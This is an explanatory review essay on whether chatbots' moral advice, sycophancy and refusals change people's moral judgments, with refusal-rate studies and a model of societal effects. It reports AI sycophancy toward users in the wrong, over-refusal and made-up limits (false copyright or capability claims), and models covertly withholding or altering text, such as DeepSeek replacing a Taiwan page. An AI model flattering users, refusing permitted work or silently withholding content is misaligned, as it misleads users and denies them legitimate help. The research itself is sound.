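Both Krügel studies measured judgments right after a single piece of advice. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested much longer conversations and checked whether the effects lasted. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that whether an act is right depends on moral rules, such as a rule against harming innocent people. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that it depends on the act's effects on everyone's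 well-being.

The researchers measured both tendencies separately, using 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them, the harm prevents something worse, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the harm does too little good to justify it, so both principles condemn it. Let $R_1$ be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the principles conflict, and $R_2$ the share when they agree. The standard formulas for the utilitarian tendency $U$ and the deontological tendency $D$ are

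$$U = R_2 - R_1, \qquad D = \frac{R_1}{1-U}$$

Someone who rejects nine of the ten unjustified harms and six of the ten useful ones has a $U$ of 0.3, because the good outcome changed their answer in three cases out of ten. Their $D$ is 0.6 divided by 0.7, or about 0.86. It measures how often they reject harm when they aren't judging by outcomes. $D$ is undefined for a perfect utilitarian, whose $U$ is 1, so Lyu and colleagues excluded five such people.

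In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all the dilemmas alone again. Each chatbot strengthened the tendency it argued for and left the other about the same. After the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological tendency and 0.98 in utilitarian tendency. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

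The difference in deontological tendency had shrunk by about 40%, though Lyu and colleagues call this "only slight decay". They also interpret the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may instead have remembered and repeated their previous answers. New dilemmas at the last session would have been a stronger test.

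The second experiment, with 274 people, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. People who had talked with the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than this group on deontological tendency and 0.75 lower on utilitarian tendency. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian tendency by 0.67 standard deviations and had no clear effect on deontological tendency.

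The result for the deontological chatbot matters most for refusals, because a chatbot that refuses on moral grounds also argues against harmful acts. Most of the other experiments can't separate the effect of a machine's objection from the effect of its permission, but in this one, people who had heard a machine object were more reluctant to approve of harm than people who had heard nothing. However, they had exchanged about 50 messages with it. The control group had no conversation, so part of the effect could come from discussing the dilemmas or from wanting to agree with the chatbot. A chatbot that discussed the dilemmas without taking sides would have helped to rule this out.

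### From dilemmas to policies

Participants in the second experiment also rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce, none of which they had discussed with the chatbot. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much the deontological chatbot changed these ratings by strengthening participants' deontological tendencies. On a seven-point scale, this indirect effect lowered agreement by 0.52 points for freedom of abortion, 0.44 for mandatory vaccination, 0.31 for the use of any method, including torture, to interrogate terrorists, and 0.22 for a ban on private gun ownership. The effect was significant for agreement with ten of the policies and for voting intentions on all 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any of them.

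These policies were all presented as new, though they don't belong to one political camp. The researchers had predicted that people who focus on rules would rather leave things as they are than risk taking part in a wrong. A simpler explanation is that participants kept saying no after spending the session with a chatbot that repeatedly argued against the proposed act.

An indirect effect is the part of the difference between two groups that a statistical model attributes to one pathway, in this case the change in deontological tendency. The researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots but not to moral tendencies, so the model may overstate the effect if some other trait makes people both score high on this measure and dislike new policies. Several of the estimates were also barely significant. The experiment therefore gives weaker evidence of a change in policy views than of a change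 in how people judged the dilemmas.

Lyu and colleagues deliberately gave their chatbots opposite principles, but ordinary models' advice can also favor one moral principle, and an update can change that tendency. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

### Arguing against a person's own judgment

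Krügel's participants read the advice before giving an answer, but people whose requests a chatbot refuses on moral grounds have usually already decided what they want to do. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked people for their judgments first. Researchers at Kobe University recruited 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83, who rated both versions of the trolley problem on a six-point scale. An experimenter then reminded them of their answers and played a video in which ChatGPT typed out an argument for the opposite view.

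After the counterargument, 32% of participants reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version. Those who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to change their minds in both versions, as were less confident people in the switch version. General trust in AI and experience with chatbots made no clear difference. Older people reversed their judgment more often than students, but this could be due to chance (p = .08). Few of the older people had used a chatbot before, so any effect of age is also hard to separate from unfamiliarity with chatbots.

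These percentages are hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group that heard the same argument from a person, or that answered twice without hearing any argument. The study was also not preregistered. An experimenter who repeats someone's answer and then plays a rebuttal hints fairly strongly that they should reconsider. A reversal could be as small as a step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate".

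Neither of the Krügel studies included people without advice, a gap that Tamura's first set of answers helps to fill. Before the counterargument, 27% of Tamura's participants approved of pushing the stranger, about the same as the 23% to 27% who approved after ChatGPT advised against it in the Krügel studies. The comparison is rough because the participants came from different countries and answered on different scales. But it suggests that most of the effect came from the advice to push, and that the advice not to push mainly confirmed what people already thought. Advice to lie also had a clearer effect than advice to be honest in the die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues.

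### Advice from a familiar robot

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a field study of 62 US military cadets who, unlike participants in the studies above, had already worked with their adviser, in this case for three months in a simulated command center. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, which ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers and no civilians to the reverse. The adviser first recommended in writing that they minimize total deaths, even though this meant more civilians would die. Later, the adviser recommended that they minimize civilian deaths, even though this meant more soldiers would die.

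After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. The shares are almost identical, but with groups this small, the true difference could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. After the second recommendation, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers changed them again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answers. By the end, about a third of the cadets were more protective of civilians than before any advice, and only one was less so.

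Cadets followed the robot about as often as the human, even though some said they doubted it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This fits Tamura and Landes's finding that people's trust in a machine poorly predicts how much it influences them.

Every cadet got advice, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds just because they were asked again. Every cadet also heard the two recommendations in the same order, so the second may have had more influence because it came last. No cadets got advice from a robot they had just met, so the study can't show whether three months of working together made a difference. The second recommendation mostly brought cadets back toward their original views, which suggests that the first had changed many cadets' answers without changing their values.

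### When a chatbot fails to object

A chatbot that always takes the user's side never raises a moral objection, so its effects give some idea of what people would miss without objections. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models for sycophancy on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against the poster in every case, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

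The approval can be hard to notice. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

The researchers tested these models in 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Shaoshuai Meng wrote in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that questions about the study's method and interpretation remained. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

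Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such replies affect users. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

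Participants who received an approving reply felt more in the right than those who received a disapproving one, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined conflicts and 0.49 in the real ones. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. In one experiment, telling some participants that a person had written the reply made no clear difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

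The experiments compared approval with disapproval, and no group received a neutral reply. The difference between the groups could therefore have arisen because approval made people feel more justified, because disapproval made them feel less justified, or both. This makes the results as relevant to moral objections as to sycophancy. If disapproval accounted for half of the difference in the real conflicts, the chatbot's objections lowered people's sense of being right by about half a point.

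Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral group partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Just as the robot's clarifying question implied consent, a chatbot's help with phrasing an angry message, given without comment, may imply that the anger is justified. If so, a chatbot can't avoid influencing users just by withholding its opinion.

Participants rated approving replies as better and said they were more likely to use that chatbot again, so people may come to favor chatbots that don't object. But the experiments were short, and Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who was not involved, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse in longer conversations.

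### How strong is the evidence?

The table compares the main experiments. For studies that reported many results, it shows only the one most relevant to whether a machine changed moral judgments.

| Experiment | Judgment measured | Effect | Last measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, first study | Sacrificing one person to save five | 63% or 25% approved of pushing, depending on ChatGPT's advice | Right after | Opposite advice |
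| Krügel and colleagues, follow-up | Same, bridge version only | 77% or 23% after advice without reasons | Right after | Opposite advice |
| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | 20 dilemmas | 0.90 and 0.98 standard deviations, later 0.53 and 0.73 | Two weeks later | Opposite chatbot and own earlier answers |
| Lyu and colleagues, second experiment | 20 dilemmas | 0.77 and 0.67 standard deviations | Same session | No chatbot |
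| Tamura and colleagues | Two trolley dilemmas | 32% and 37% reversed | Right after | Own earlier answers |
| *Robots in the moral loop* | Soldiers' lives against civilians' | 48% changed their answer | Right after | Human adviser and own earlier answers |
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | Own past conduct | 1.04 points out of 7 | Right after | Disapproving chatbot |

Together, these experiments suggest that people don't simply ignore what machines tell them about right and wrong. But only one compared people who heard a machine's moral views with people who didn't, and only one followed up after the session. None measured perceived norms, so people who changed their own judgment may still have believed that everyone else disagreed.

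### Would a refusal have the same effect?

Participants in the trolley experiments had to answer a hard moral question, and the advice made it easier. Someone who asks for a fake restaurant review hasn't asked a moral question and may not see one in the request. If people follow moral advice because it relieves them of a difficult choice, they have less reason to be swayed by a refusal, which gives them a problem they didn't have before. Tamura's findings on difficulty and confidence are consistent with this. Refusals should therefore have the most influence on users who already feel uneasy about their request and the least on those who have no doubts.

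Refusals also tend to be short. In the follow-up by Krügel and colleagues, a recommendation without reasons worked as well as one with reasons, which suggests that brevity weakens a refusal's influence less than one might expect. But the recommendation told people which choice was right, and "I can't help with that" does not. Brevity may matter more for how long an effect lasts. The only evidence of an effect after two weeks comes from people who had exchanged about 50 messages with a chatbot, and a one-sentence refusal could be forgotten much sooner.

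The most serious doubt about extending these results to refusals is that refused users have something to lose. Nobody in the trolley experiments wanted the stranger dead, so participants lost nothing by changing their minds. A refusal denies users something they want, which gives them a reason to reject the objection that comes with it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the effect on people's sense of being right was about half as large for real conflicts as for the first set of imagined ones, and the effect on their willingness to make amends was about a third as large. The designs also differed in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if people defend their own conduct more than a stranger's. Robots' appeals to honesty also had little clear effect on people who could earn money by cheating.

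The live chats still show that a machine can influence people who have something to defend. But those participants had agreed to discuss their conduct, and the disapproving chatbot had eight turns to persuade them. A user who has just received a refusal can close the window or try another chatbot.

A refusal has an advantage over a verdict because it is also an act. A colleague who won't sign an inflated expense claim is more convincing than one who calls it dishonest and signs it anyway, partly because refusing could cause trouble at work. A chatbot doesn't risk a friendship by refusing, but the company behind it risks annoying a paying customer. Users may therefore take a refusal as a sign that somebody considers the matter important, though not necessarily for moral reasons.

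Krügel and colleagues suggest training chatbots to give another kind of refusal, declining to say whether an act is right, so that they don't sway people. They note that a chatbot may fail to recognize moral questions, and that one that declined every time would be fairly useless. By the time of their follow-up, ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. This kind of refusal contains no objection to the act. If people take neutrality for approval, as they often did in Cheng and colleagues' work, it could make the act seem more acceptable.

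A single refusal probably changes moral judgments less than the verdicts in these experiments did, because most people who receive one have already made up their minds and want help. It is less clear whether a refusal has more influence than the same objection followed by help. To test this, researchers could have a chatbot tell two groups of users who request a fake restaurant review that it would deceive diners, then write the review for only one group. A week later, they could ask both groups how acceptable it would be for someone else to post a fake review. The group that was refused should be stricter if refusing makes the objection more credible, but more lenient if frustration matters more. A third group that got the review without comment would show whether the objection had any effect at all.

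## What deployed models refuse and how often people hear it

A single refusal probably does little to change a user's moral views, so whether refusals matter to a whole society depends on how many people hear them and what they are about.

### How many people ask

Zheng, Law and colleagues report in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that OpenAI counted 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. OpenAI announced in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that the total had reached 1.2 billion by September.

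Some of these people ask chatbots directly for moral advice. Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in 2025 about how often they did this. People who were more religious asked more often, apparently because they seek moral advice more in general, including from sources unrelated to AI or religion. A chatbot's opinion is then one of several they hear, which may weaken its influence.

Chatbots also raise moral objections with people who never wanted advice, such as someone who asks for a fake restaurant review. Counting only advice seekers would miss these people, so a better measure of exposure is how often chatbots refuse or object in ordinary use.

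### Refusals in ordinary conversations

In one of the few such measurements, Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models sorted the conversations and no human read them. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) in which Claude's replies depended more on interpretation than on facts.

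Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of these conversations and mildly resisted them in 2.4%. Strong resistance meant refusing a request or actively promoting opposing values, so the 3.0% includes some conversations in which Claude raised a moral objection without refusing. It mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or explicit content, such as hacking techniques.

Claude strongly resisted in about 1.3% of all conversations, assuming it never did so in the factual ones. The true share could be higher, because the factual conversations might include requests that Claude would resist, such as one for instructions on making a poison. At 1.3%, someone who has one conversation a day would get about five refusals or strong objections a year. If OpenAI's 1.2 billion users each had one conversation a week and the rate were the same, together they would get nearly 16 million a week.

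These estimates are rough because they apply one company's rate from early 2025 to another company's users. Refusals are also probably spread unevenly. A person who keeps trying to get hacking instructions may get dozens in an evening, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may go a year without one.

Huang and colleagues also found that Claude usually left its values implicit in ordinary helpful replies and stated them more openly when it resisted or reframed what users wanted. Even if refusals are rare, they may therefore account for much of the explicit moral talk that users hear from chatbots.

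### Why test results are a poor guide

Most published refusal rates come from collections of harmful requests. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and found that the models did not comply 77% of the time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Most users would never notice this large difference because they don't make such requests.

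Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, the model gave a harmless reply to 99.53% of the harmful requests. The harmless requests all touched on sensitive subjects, and the model's rate of over-refusal (refusing a harmless request) was 0.34%.

At these rates, how often users hear a refusal, and how often that refusal is a mistake, depends heavily on how many requests are harmful. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations contained a harmful request, the model would refuse about 100 harmful requests and 34 harmless ones, so users would hear a refusal in 1.3% of conversations. If only 10 did, users would hear a refusal in about 0.4% of conversations, and more than three quarters of those refusals would be mistakes.

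This example overstates the number of mistakes, since few ordinary requests are as sensitive as those in the test. But it shows how over-refusals can make up much of the refusals people hear, even when a model rarely over-refuses. In the older Chatbot Arena data, too, most of the requests that drew ethical refusals seemed harmless.

Measured rates varied widely for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model. Anthropic released it with filters that pass risky queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and said the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester saw them trigger on about 8% of economically useful tasks. Another tester recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

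Even the figure for ordinary sessions doesn't measure how often people heard an objection, because when a filter passes a query to another model, that model may answer it without objecting.

Exposure to refusals can also differ between people who ask the same thing. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can be made more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two users could therefore make the same request and form different ideas of what the chatbot treats as acceptable.

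### What models refuse and how they explain it

In the study by Li and colleagues, models declined 95% of requests involving violent crime and 92% of those involving sex crimes, but only 47% of those for specialized advice. They gave an ethical reason in 70% of their refusals, cited policy in 6% and inability in 1%, and gave no reason in 23%.

Ethical reasons are probably less common in everyday use, where people often ask for things that a chatbot can't do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 selected programming conversations with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot refused in 138 of them, typically with a phrase such as "As an AI language model, I cannot". The selection method made refusals more common in the sample than in programming chats generally. Refusals like these are about a machine's limits rather than right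 and wrong, and the researchers found that some of the stated limits weren't real.

Which chatbot a person uses also affects how much moral talk they hear. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals of harmful requests, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Newer OpenAI models explained their refusals more and condemned requests more often.

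At the same time, apologies almost disappeared. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in 4% or fewer. Refusals from later models therefore express disapproval less gently.

Models also condemned some requests when doing so could cause harm. About 40% of their refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm called the request or its intent wrong. The researchers point out that clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude toward people in that situation, who may already feel ashamed.

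### Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia

Refusals on disputed subjects could influence opinion more than refusals to help with violent crime, which almost everyone already condemns. Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman to track how often models refuse to discuss social issues.

They started with 401 social issues from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and added 20 topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and translated them into Chinese. Every two weeks, they sent the pages with the prompt "repeat after me:" to all the models in English, and also to DeepSeek, a Chinese company's chatbot, in Chinese. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases or an error code. They also ran the English pages through OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

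The table shows the share of pages that each system refused or flagged in the summer of 2025.

| System | All pages | Sensitive Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

People rarely ask chatbots to recite Wikipedia, so the percentages say little about ordinary use. Their value lies in comparing systems on identical material.

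GPT-4.1 seems to refuse about three times as often as GPT-5, but nearly all of this gap comes from refusals that cite the text's length. These made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, both models would refuse a little over 1% of the time. However, length may not always have been the real cause. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", calling it very long and sensitive, yet the researchers found more than 380 cases where longer articles were repeated in full.

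DeepSeek refused pages on sensitive Chinese topics about equally often in English and Chinese, but it was more likely to give a reason in English and tended to return an error code in Chinese. In February 2025, it refused to repeat a page about Taiwan in Chinese, English, Spanish and French, but not in Russian. By April, it was replacing the page's text with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". A user who hadn't read the original might not have realized that anything was missing.

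Chinese models don't necessarily refuse more in general. Among the models that Li and colleagues tested, a version of Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied at least partly with 38% of harmful requests, more than any other model. Llama-3.1-8B, from the American company Meta, complied with 8%. Countries and companies differ in what they treat as sensitive, and a single overall refusal rate doesn't show those differences.

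### Sudden changes

Dai and colleagues also saw refusal rates change without any announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while the rates for GPT-5 and the moderation filter didn't rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later.

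The percentages make the changes sound bigger than they were because each topic had only about ten pages. GPT-5's increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The reason given in GPT-5's output was that they contained dangerous procedural details or medical instructions.

To check whether the change was due to chance, the researchers sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It openly refused to repeat "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat it the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated comparison page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests. The extra tests suggest that GPT-4.1 does tend to refuse pages about abortion, but they show that a single reply can be misleading.

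That same week, Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills. The researchers stress that they can only speculate about a connection. A change made to the model for another reason could have had the same effect.

Some of the changes over time were probably random. For 173 of the 3,121 pages, GPT-4.1 repeated the text on some attempts and refused on others, compared with 7 pages for DeepSeek in English. Users who try again after a GPT-4.1 refusal may therefore get the text, which gives them good reason not to take the refusal seriously. DeepSeek will usually give the same answer again, so its refusals may seem like a firm rule.

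### When a business rule sounds like a moral one

A refusal can have many causes, and only some of them have anything to do with whether the request is wrong.

- **Likely harm.** In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude declined to say what dose of an illegal drug to inject.
- **Law and government demands.** China requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's refusals may show what the state demands and not what the company's staff believe. Governments can also apply pressure as customers. In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that federal agencies would buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral".
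- **Business interests.** Anthropic limited how well Claude Fable 5 helps people build advanced language models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the company noted that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service. It also gave a safety reason, that it didn't want to speed up the developers most willing to break those terms. According to Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, users at first couldn't see when these limits applied, but Anthropic later made them visible.
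- **Error.** OpenAI's moderation filter flagged a biographical passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. It also flagged descriptions of police dramas. Anthropic had to retrain a filter for Fable 5 because it blocked too many harmless questions about biology.

A company's concern for its reputation is harder to identify from outside. GPT-4.1 refused pages about American politicians more than any other category, possibly because OpenAI wanted to avoid controversy. But those pages may also be long, and GPT-4.1 often refused long pages.

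Users can't rely on the model's explanation to learn which cause led to a refusal. Dai and colleagues caution that models learned to produce the wording of these explanations, which may not describe why they refused.

One over-refusal in their study could lead a user to mistake a legal rule for a moral one. GPT models sometimes declined to repeat Wikipedia articles because of copyright, although Wikipedia's licenses let people copy its text if they credit it. If a teacher asks a chatbot to put a Wikipedia article into a handout and it refuses, citing copyright, the teacher may assume that copying the article is illegal. Since most people disapprove of taking others' work, the teacher may also come to see copying it as unfair to its writers, and think less of a colleague who does so.

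The volunteers who wrote the article agreed to let others copy it. If the model learned to cite copyright because its maker wanted to avoid lawsuits, the teacher now holds a moral belief that began as a company's legal precaution.

GPT-5 declined to repeat a page about the "Weinstein effect", which names people accused of sexual harassment or assault, because the allegations could be defamatory. A user might make a similar mistake about a more serious norm and conclude that it is wrong to name the accused, when the stated concern was legal risk. The researchers studied only the replies and did not test whether people draw such conclusions.

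### A tendency to answer "no"

Models can also seem to disapprove of an act because of how a user phrases the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a 2025 study in which Vanessa Cheung and colleagues at University College London gave moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 and compared the models' answers with people's. The study covered verdicts and advice, not refusals.

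In one dilemma, you hate your job, but it helps a lot of people. Across such dilemmas, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required them to act or to carry on as before. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People also tend to judge causing harm more harshly than allowing it, and the models showed a stronger form of this bias.

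The researchers also wrote dilemmas based on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and asked about both acting and not acting. A consistent adviser who answers "no" to "Should I leave the meeting to help my roommate?" should answer "yes" to "Should I stay in the meeting instead?" The models often answered "no" to both. The gap between "yes" and "no" was 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points for the four models and 4.6 for people.

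The researchers suggest that this bias came from fine-tuning, a part of post-training. The general text that models learn from first is a less likely source, since people don't show the same bias. The people who judged answers during fine-tuning may have liked cautious replies and never seen the same question asked the other way round.

A bias toward "no" can make a model object to an act or permit it, depending on how the user words the question. "No" is a moral objection if the user asks "Is it OK to skip my sister's wedding?" but gives permission if the user asks "Would I be wrong to skip it?" This might help explain why models can seem both too strict and sycophantic. The models in Cheung's study date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones may answer more consistently.

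### From flat refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed how its models refuse when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the company had trained earlier models to judge the user's intent and then either answer fully or refuse. As a result, the response depended too much on how the request was worded. For example, o3, an earlier model, gave full details of the battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound when the request read like an engineering problem, but replied only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

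The new method, called safe completion, judges the reply instead of the request. During training, each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, $h$, and another for safety, $s$. The reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, giving a reward of 0.1. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safe might score 0.6 and 1, giving a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to avoid flat refusals even when it can't safely do what the user wants.

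GPT-5 refused to give the firework details or calculate the chance of a misfire. It explained that such guidance "could enable harmful or unsafe use", then recommended safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. Under the new rules, the model should still politely decline if a user states an intention to cause harm.

OpenAI had outside reviewers compare replies from o3 and GPT-5 to 2,000 requests, many of which involved illegal behavior. The reviewers considered GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. They rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, compared with 85% of o3's. The two models differed in more than their safety training, but GPT-5's new safety training method also made replies more helpful in a comparison of otherwise similar models.

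Safe completions could strengthen moral influence in some conversations and weaken it in others. Users who get an open refusal are more likely to hear a reason, which they can learn from. Others get a general answer without the risky details, and the research on wording suggests they may not notice that the model has withheld anything.

Dai and colleagues consider this second outcome deceptive because the replies look cooperative while limiting what users can read. GPT-5 sometimes offered a "neutral" summary in place of the text, or a version without the graphic parts. In other cases, models agreed to repeat a page and then stopped partway. The system didn't count these replies as refusals, so GPT-5 openly refuses less often than GPT-4.1 but may not withhold less.

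## Whether many small effects could shift a society's norms

Even if a single refusal barely changes anyone's moral judgment, chatbots talk with so many people that the effects might add up. A simple formula shows what the total depends on:

$$\text{average shift} = \text{share who hear a relevant refusal} \times \text{immediate shift} \times \text{fraction that lasts}$$

Nobody has measured, for any norm, how many people hear a moral refusal, how far it shifts their views, and how much of that shift lasts, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that over a year 5% of a country's adults ask a chatbot for a fake review and hear a moral refusal. The refusal makes them rate fake reviews 0.2 points less permissible on a seven-point scale, and a tenth of that shift remains at the end of the year. The average shift across all adults is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001 points, the same as if one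 adult in a thousand had become stricter by a full point.

| Case | Share who hear it | Immediate shift | Fraction that lasts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 0.2 | 10% | 0.001 |
| Ten times as many hearers | 50% | 0.2 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Five times the immediate shift | 5% | 1.0 | 10% | 0.005 |
| No fading | 5% | 0.2 | 100% | 0.01 |
| All three changes | 50% | 1.0 | 100% | 0.5 |
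| Few hearers and a weak effect | 0.5% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.000025 |

The last two results differ by a factor of 20,000. A large audience alone doesn't guarantee a large effect on a society, because another factor can be small enough to cancel it out.

The immediate shift is an average, so it can hide opposite reactions. If 60% of hearers became stricter by 0.5 points and 40% became more lenient by 0.25 points out of irritation, the average shift would be the same 0.2. If half became stricter and half more lenient by equal amounts, the average shift would be zero, but people would disagree more.

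### How much of a shift lasts

Experiments on persuasion by chatbots give very different figures for how much of the effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with GPT-4o about British political issues kept 36% to 42% of their immediate effect after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect on people's attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, about 15% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4.

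*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an effect that lasted better. A conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large 14 days later.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* provides the most relevant evidence because it measured moral judgments. The chatbot's effect on them had not faded after two weeks. But the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of a nine-point scale, arguing for leniency if they had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Extreme answers tend to be followed by more moderate ones even when nobody argues, because chance helped make them extreme, an effect called regression to the mean.

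First ratings averaged about 6, so the low ratings (3.2 on average) were further from the mean than the high ones (7.5). Regression to the mean would therefore move the low ratings more, and they rose by 1.25 points while the high ones fell by 0.39. The researchers say that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean as the explanation. Their control condition alone doesn't rule it out, because it averaged high and low ratings together, so movements toward the middle from both sides would largely cancel out.

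All of these effects followed a conversation, so it may be generous to guess that a tenth of a one-sentence refusal's effect lasts a year.

### What the formula leaves out

Some people hear the same refusal many times. If each refusal shifts a person by 0.2 points and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next, the total levels off at about 0.4 points. If nine tenths fades in between, it levels off at about 0.22, hardly more than after a single refusal. Repetition therefore adds little when the effect fades quickly, unless the refusals come very close together. Later refusals probably also have less effect than the first, because the person learns nothing new from them.

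*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an eight-week field test in which an AI covertly tried to shift people's views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It had about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation in a survey, which moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Such surveys usually measure views right after the conversation, so part of the gap may be due to fading. Even so, the result is a reason not to multiply a laboratory effect by the number of conversations people have.

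The formula also leaves out people's influence on each other. Suppose that when refusals make one person a point stricter, that person's remarks make friends half a point stricter in total, the friends' remarks add a quarter of a point among their own friends, and so on. The total shift is then twice the original (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and the starting case rises from 0.001 to 0.002 points. If each point produced a further 0.9 points, the total would be ten times the original. If each point produced a full point or more, the change would keep spreading until no one was left to influence.

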